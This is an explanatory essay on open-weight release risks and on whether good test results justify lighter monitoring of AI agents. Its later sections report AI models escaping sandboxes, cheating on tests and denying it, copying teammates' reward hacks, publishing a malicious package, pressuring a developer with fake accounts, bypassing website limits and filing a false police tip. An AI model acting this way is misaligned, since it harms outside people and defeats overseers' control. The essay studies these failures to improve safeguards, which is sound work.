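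The comparison with other open models errs in the opposite direction. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them and overstated how much gpt-oss would add. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that gpt-oss adds little to what attackers can already do than that it cannot do harm.

The margin below the threshold was also thin. In July 2025, a month before the release, OpenAI had treated another product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. Most of the tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous work, so a model that scores below o3 on them may not be less useful to an attacker.

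### Removing knowledge before training

A more ambitious way to support the claim that a model cannot do harm is to keep dangerous material out of its training data. OpenAI tried a version of this with gpt-oss by filtering out hazardous biology and roughly halving several biology datasets. These changes made no measurable difference. gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. One possible explanation is that half the documents on a subject may still contain most of the facts.

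O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered more thoroughly in *Deep Ignorance*. They compiled a list of terms from about 24,000 papers on dual-use biology and flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training data. In the strictest version, they skipped this step and discarded everything flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

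Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data. On questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, the models trained on filtered data scored no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

The filtered models also resisted about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, the longest attack O'Brien and colleagues tried. Attackers can usually undo safeguards added after training within a few hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text did not bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid one of the best existing safeguards.

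The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which costs around $100 at a few dollars per processor-hour. An attacker who can afford that can probably afford ten times as much. O'Brien and colleagues argue that obtaining the text would be harder. The harmless stand-in dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a dangerous dataset would need rarer expertise. Producing one would be beyond many individuals, but a state could pay for it, and the resulting model would be as easy to copy as the original.

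### When the prompt contains the answer

Filtering training data keeps facts out of a model but leaves its ability to read and reason. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology paper abstracts and put the relevant abstract in each prompt. The filtered models and the unfiltered one then both performed well. An attacker can therefore get around the filtering by giving the model a search tool or a folder of papers.

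O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search can find the information, a person could read it without the model's help. This is a good answer when the attacker needs one fact from one paper, but it is weaker when the attacker needs someone to combine fifty papers and spot the mistakes in them, which a capable model could do.

Adding circuit-breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles the model's processing of dangerous subjects, stopped the model from using the abstract. But combining fine-tuning with an abstract in the prompt defeated every defence tested. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore treats filtering as one of the most durable defences available but advises developers not to rely on it alone.

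### Stronger filters in 2026

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, which removes a dangerous sentence and keeps the harmless text around it. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction in computing power.

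The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of large models. Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model has to understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. The filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered data while also actively suppressing medical knowledge. For a model with a billion parameters, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore that knowledge as after filtering alone.

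These models are tiny by current standards. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, over 1,500 times as many as the largest model Rathi and Radford trained. The results also concern factual knowledge in text, but developers have often relied on filtering for open biological models, which work with genes and proteins. Evo 2's training data, for example, exclude the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the findings from language models apply to biological models.

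Hacking may be the hardest subject to filter out of training data. A model can write good essays without training on virology, but finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, so filtering out hacking could also make a model worse at fixing code. Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

### What Moonshot cut from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to solve that problem in Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched on 23 October 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is K3 with much more training. The model got steadily better at breaking into software during this training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

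Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test, in which a model has three attempts to exploit a recently disclosed flaw in real software. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material removed (released) | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
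| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% |

Few developers publish a comparison like this of a model with and without a safety measure. But the extra training raised K3's score by 57 points and the removal lowered it by fewer than 10, so the released model kept about five sixths of the gain. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker could recover the lost points by giving the released model four or five attempts instead of three.

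A score of 81% cannot support a claim that the model cannot do harm. Moonshot cannot rely on the strong results for filtered models either, because it cut the material at later stages of training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start. The scores also do not show how much fine-tuning it would take to restore the missing 9.5 points.

Moonshot instead argues that K3.1 Pro adds little because it is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The company does not want open models to extend what AI can do in cyberattacks, and the delay gives defenders some time to find flaws with the closed models first. But attackers cannot use those closed models freely, because their developers run filters and ban accounts. When government testers compared K3 with closed American models, they had the closed models' safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer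 cannot do. An open model may therefore be the best tool an attacker can get, even if it is weaker than a closed model with safeguards.

DeepSeek's open model, V4.1-Flash, is a fairer comparison and gives Moonshot a better argument. K3.1 Pro scored below V4.1-Flash with the security material removed, but would have scored above it with the material kept. On this test, removing the material kept K3.1 Pro from raising the level of hacking skill in open models. The evidence is thin because it comes from one test that Moonshot designed and ran itself. If the test had 100 tasks, a gap of 4.7 points between the two models could easily be chance.

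### How the three claims age

The evidence for releasing an open-weight model without a filter has to remain valid for as long as people use the model, because there is no filter for the developer to update when attackers change their methods.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What undermines it later |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do serious harm | Failed attempts to fine-tune it for harm; filtered training data that withstand tampering | Better training methods, data and tools |
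| The model will not do harm | Refusal rates | The first published copy that does not refuse |
| The model adds little | Comparison with models that attackers can already use, fine-tuned in the same way | A baseline that rises with each release |

Evidence that a model lacks a capability can quickly go out of date, as it did for Kimi K3. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3 on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the best models did so on about 20 of the flaws. Three months later, further training by Moonshot had raised K3's score on the company's own hacking test from 33.3% to 90.5%. Few attackers have Moonshot's computers or expertise, but any who do can start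 from the same public weights.

The claim that a model adds little risk tends to become more true after its release, because stronger models appear and attackers move on to them. But relying on this claim repeatedly is dangerous because small increases in risk add up over many releases, just as small losses of accuracy can over successive updates to a medical device. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk. For example, a developer could set a score above which it will not release a model, whatever its rivals have published.

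Comparisons with closed models go out of date too. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI put the lag of open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. A developer that waits for closed models to be released first therefore gives defenders less time to prepare than before.

### The case for openness

These risks must be weighed against large benefits. Open weights let universities and small companies study and adapt models they could not afford to train, and they prevent a few firms from controlling the technology. The release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety research on a model close to the best available. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so others could study the effects of filtering.

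Open weights also help defenders. Moonshot cites teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. During the break-in at Hugging Face, an open model on the company's own machines would have had no outside filter to block its staff. The developer of an open model also cannot withdraw it from users or tighten its safeguards without warning. These benefits easily justify releasing a model that is far below any dangerous threshold. The decision is difficult when a model is close to the threshold, as gpt-oss was in biology, or already highly skilled, as K3.1 Pro is at hacking.

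A developer can keep some control for longer by releasing a model in stages. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot first offered K3.1 Pro through its own service and published the weights in early November. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights of K3, AISI and CAISI published results showing that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Moonshot could still have taken those results into account.

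If a developer hosts a model on its own service for two weeks before releasing the weights and sees no misuse, that is weak evidence about misuse after release, because an attacker who plans to fine-tune the model can wait for the weights. The developer would learn more by using those two weeks to let outsiders try to fine-tune the model for harmful uses, since they may think of methods that its own staff did not.

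## Good behaviour in tests as a reason to monitor AI agents less

Biology and cybersecurity filters stop people from misusing a model. Developers use other safeguards against what the model itself might do, especially when it works as an agent, carrying out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. They run the agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits the files and networks it can reach), monitor its actions, and sometimes require a person to approve the riskiest ones. All of this costs money and slows the agent down, so a developer whose model does well in safety tests may want to do less of it. The argument for lighter monitoring has two premises and a conclusion:

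1. The model behaves well in tests.
2. The tests resemble real use.
3. The model will therefore behave well in real use, so it needs less monitoring.

During 2026 the evidence for the first premise became stronger, while the second became harder to defend.

### Better results in a weakened sandbox

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an evaluation that Anthropic uses to test whether its models stay inside a sandbox. Siren gives an agent a routine task in a sandbox with a deliberate weakness, and places something that would help, such as a file or a password, outside the sandbox. Recent Claude models misbehave in these scenarios far less often than earlier ones.

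*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Siren covers more than 1,700 scenarios and that Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards built into its products. The results are therefore evidence about the models alone, unlike the Therac-20's accident record.

Anthropic distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without a reasonable justification. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models still reach outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but make unjustified use of what they find in only 0.6% to 1.6%. For Mythos 5, the rate of unjustified use was 25.8%. A developer that wants to relax its checks on the sandbox's boundary should look at how often the models reach outside, because an agent that habitually tries to get out will find any weakness the engineers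 missed.

Siren also shows how much the safeguards contribute. Anthropic tried three together: written rules about the sandbox, a check on each action before it runs, and a way for the agent to report a weakness. With all three, unjustified use fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the five other models. The worst and best models then looked almost equally good, as the two filter-trained robot controllers did while their filter was running. Removing the safeguards from Mythos 5 would multiply its rate of unjustified use by about 250.

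Siren's scenarios are deliberately tempting, so its percentages do not predict how often an agent will misbehave at work. Suppose that 1 task in 10,000 is that tempting and a company runs a million tasks a day. A model that misbehaves in 1% of those tempting tasks would do so about once a day, and Mythos 5 about 26 times. Whether one incident a day is acceptable depends on what the agent can access. In May 2026 Anthropic warned that better results on behaviour tests do not necessarily mean less risk, because more capable models are also better at finding unexpected ways round restrictions.

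Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models do better. Training them to respect boundaries may have helped. If the training environments resembled Siren's, the models' scores may also have improved more than their behaviour elsewhere. Other tests were less favourable. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that when the UK's AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

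### When the model suspects a test

A test is less informative about ordinary use if the model can recognise it as a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 scenarios and the model misbehaves in none of them. By the rule of three, its rate of misbehaviour in such scenarios is below about 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't, and with 40 clean runs the upper limit rises to 7.5%. To count the other 960 as well, the developer has to assume that the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test.

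The 96% figure does not show that the model misbehaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. A driver who never speeds and one who slows down only for speed cameras leave the same camera record, which cannot be used to distinguish them but gives no reason to accuse either. Noticing a test may also just be a sign of ability, since a capable model is more likely to spot an implausible file or an oddly convenient password. And a model can consider that a situation might be a test without believing that it is one.

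UK AISI was similarly cautious about its own finding that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7, two earlier Anthropic models, spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests. It did not conclude that they never would, because the tests covered only a limited number of scenarios and the models might have recognised the tests and behaved differently. When sabotage was already under way at the start of a scenario, Mythos Preview also continued it about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6, so its good behaviour depended partly on the starting point.

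### Agents that see each other's work

Deployment conditions can also change a model's behaviour when it does not know whether it is being tested. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the automatic checks was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy the faulty check and told them to report any task they could not complete. Even so, 7% of the agents working alone cheated.

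Vaid then let agents read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions. When the file showed a cheat that the automatic checks had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the file showed only honest work. The model was the same throughout and only the conditions had changed, much as Ariane 5 used nearly the same inertial software as Ariane 4. A developer who tested agents one at a time would have seen a low cheating rate and had no warning of the high one.

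Even one sentence could greatly change how often agents cheated. When Vaid told single agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible checks, 30 of 68 cheated, though none had seen another agent cheat. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file cheated.

Large teams make a first cheat more likely. If each agent has a 1 in 100 chance of cheating unprompted, a team of 256 has a more than 90% chance of containing at least one cheater. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Detecting a cheat did not fully stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the rejected work still cheated.

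Claude Opus 5.5 was unaffected and reported the faulty check in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This supports trusting it more than the other models in teams. But Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the model version and the setting.

Vaid's experiments were also unusual because honest agents could never pass every check, and in most of them the researcher planted the first cheat. When the large networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The experiments therefore do not show how often deployed teams cheat, but they show that a test of one agent can be a poor guide to how the same model behaves in a team.

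### Evaluations that reached real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations built by an outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic had switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards, which is normal when testers want to measure a model's full ability.

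In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new packages for danger. One machine leaked its access credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. During the run, the model usually described its surroundings as a simulation, despite strong evidence that they were real.

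Anthropic's pre-release audit had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic found the first three incidents, which involved six runs, by searching about 141,000 transcripts, so a few thousand more evaluations of the same kind would probably not have found the behaviour. But when Anthropic recreated the important conditions, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The behaviour was rare in the evaluations because few of them combined a task that had no permitted solution with conflicting signs about whether the situation was real. Anthropic needed a test that combined these conditions, and running more of the same evaluations would have helped much less.

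Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took such actions about 30% of the time, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. It was, so the figure may overstate how often they would do the same to a real system. A model that suspects it is being tested may therefore behave worse than it would in real use, because nobody seems at risk, or better, because testers seem to be watching.

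Anthropic found that the safeguards it had switched off would have helped, because the cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. In August, it acknowledged that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When that layer failed, only the model's own judgement could keep it out of real systems. Anthropic also acknowledged that its earlier monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

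AISI had a similar incident in its own testing of Mythos 5, this time with internet access it had deliberately allowed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because their training improved or because they knew they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Improved training would be a reason to trust the newer models with less monitoring, but if they behaved better because they recognised the test, the results are little evidence of how they will behave in deployment.

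Both organisations tightened their safeguards. Anthropic paused some evaluations and restarted them with live monitoring that can stop a run. AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most testing with tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

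### Actions on real websites

In October, Anthropic disclosed a further set of incidents, which it considered much less severe. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
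- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits on a browsing tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic found that the cases had little effect, but notified the agencies and briefed the White House. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields blank.

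*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The company restored a safeguard because of what its models had done on real websites, in some cases while staff were using the models for their own work. Those cases are in-service evidence, like the freeway incidents that led California to restrict Waymo.

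The restriction weakens the argument for monitoring agents less. An evaluation without the live web is safer for everyone outside the company, but it resembles real use less closely, so a developer cannot treat good results from it as direct evidence of how an agent will behave on the open internet.

### Making tests more like real use

One way to defend the second premise is to make the tests more realistic. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises software developers to make tool responses and data realistic, because inconsistencies can reveal that a scenario is a test. Vaid suggests that evaluations should let agents see other agents' graded work. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include an exercise with a faulty configuration and no permitted solution.

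These changes answer specific objections, and developers can measure whether they work. If a more realistic version of a test cut the share of runs in which the model suspects an evaluation from 96% to 50%, 1,000 scenarios would include about 500 runs without suspicion instead of 40. If the model misbehaved in none of them, developers could put an upper limit of 0.6% on its rate of misbehaviour in such runs, instead of 7.5%.

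Tests will probably get harder to make realistic as models get better at noticing small inconsistencies. Even a realistic test cannot show how a model behaves under conditions that nobody thought to include. Anthropic now tests for the combination of conditions that led to the summer's incidents, but thinks its tests probably have other gaps.

### Looking inside the model

A model may suspect it is being tested without writing anything about it, so developers also examine its internal activity. Anthropic did this with transcripts of Mythos 5.2's behaviour audits, and the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results. In 43% of the transcripts, the internal readings linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

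These figures suggest that awareness often influences what the model does, but they do not show whether it makes the model safer, more reckless or just more talkative. The forum post criticises Anthropic for not estimating the direction or size of the effect. Without that estimate, readers of the audit cannot tell how much to adjust the good results.

The tools' results are also uncertain. One tool that Anthropic used on the July incidents translates a model's internal activity into paragraphs of ordinary language, but those paragraphs can contain fabrications. Another only measures how closely the activity is associated with particular words. The tools weakly suggested that Mythos 5's statements about being in a simulation were sometimes more confident than its internal state. That is a useful warning, but it would be weak evidence for removing a monitor.

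Developers can measure the effect of awareness more directly by changing the evidence the model sees. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 transcript from the point where the model was about to commit to its attack, and added signs that the system was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from using its original route to publish the package.

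This was a bad result for Mythos 5, because the model continued even when it recognised that the danger might be real. If another model kept behaving well in the same experiment as it saw more signs that the situation was real, the developer would have evidence that its good behaviour did not depend on suspecting a test. The replays would still need to be realistic, and Anthropic acknowledges that its edited transcripts did not perfectly reproduce the original environment.

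### Records from monitored use

Records of real work avoid the question of whether a test resembles real work, at least when the model will be doing the same kind of work. If reviewers only read the logs afterwards, the records show how the model behaved without their intervention. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, reports rates from such a review. The model got round restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 1 in 500,000. Anthropic nevertheless advised early users not to deploy the model unmonitored.

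That advice is consistent with the low rates. Over ten million responses, a rate just below 1 in 10,000 would mean nearly 1,000 cases of getting round a restriction, a few of which could be serious. The rates also include only the misbehaviour that reviewers recognised. A developer can estimate how much reviewers miss by planting known examples in the logs, just as it can plant dangerous requests to test a classifier. Embedded assessors could check the result, since outsiders rarely see the logs.

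Incident records may become less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they expected. A fall in recorded incidents could then mean that agents are behaving better or that reviewers are missing more. To tell which, the developer has to keep measuring the share of misbehaviour that reviewers miss.

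Each record also covers only one model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November, which left little time to build a record of either before its successor arrived. Newer models also do not always behave better. In Anthropic's recreations of the summer's incidents, Mythos 5 was more willing than any other model tested to leave its sandbox or attack outside systems. The low rates recorded for Mythos Preview a few months earlier did not predict this.
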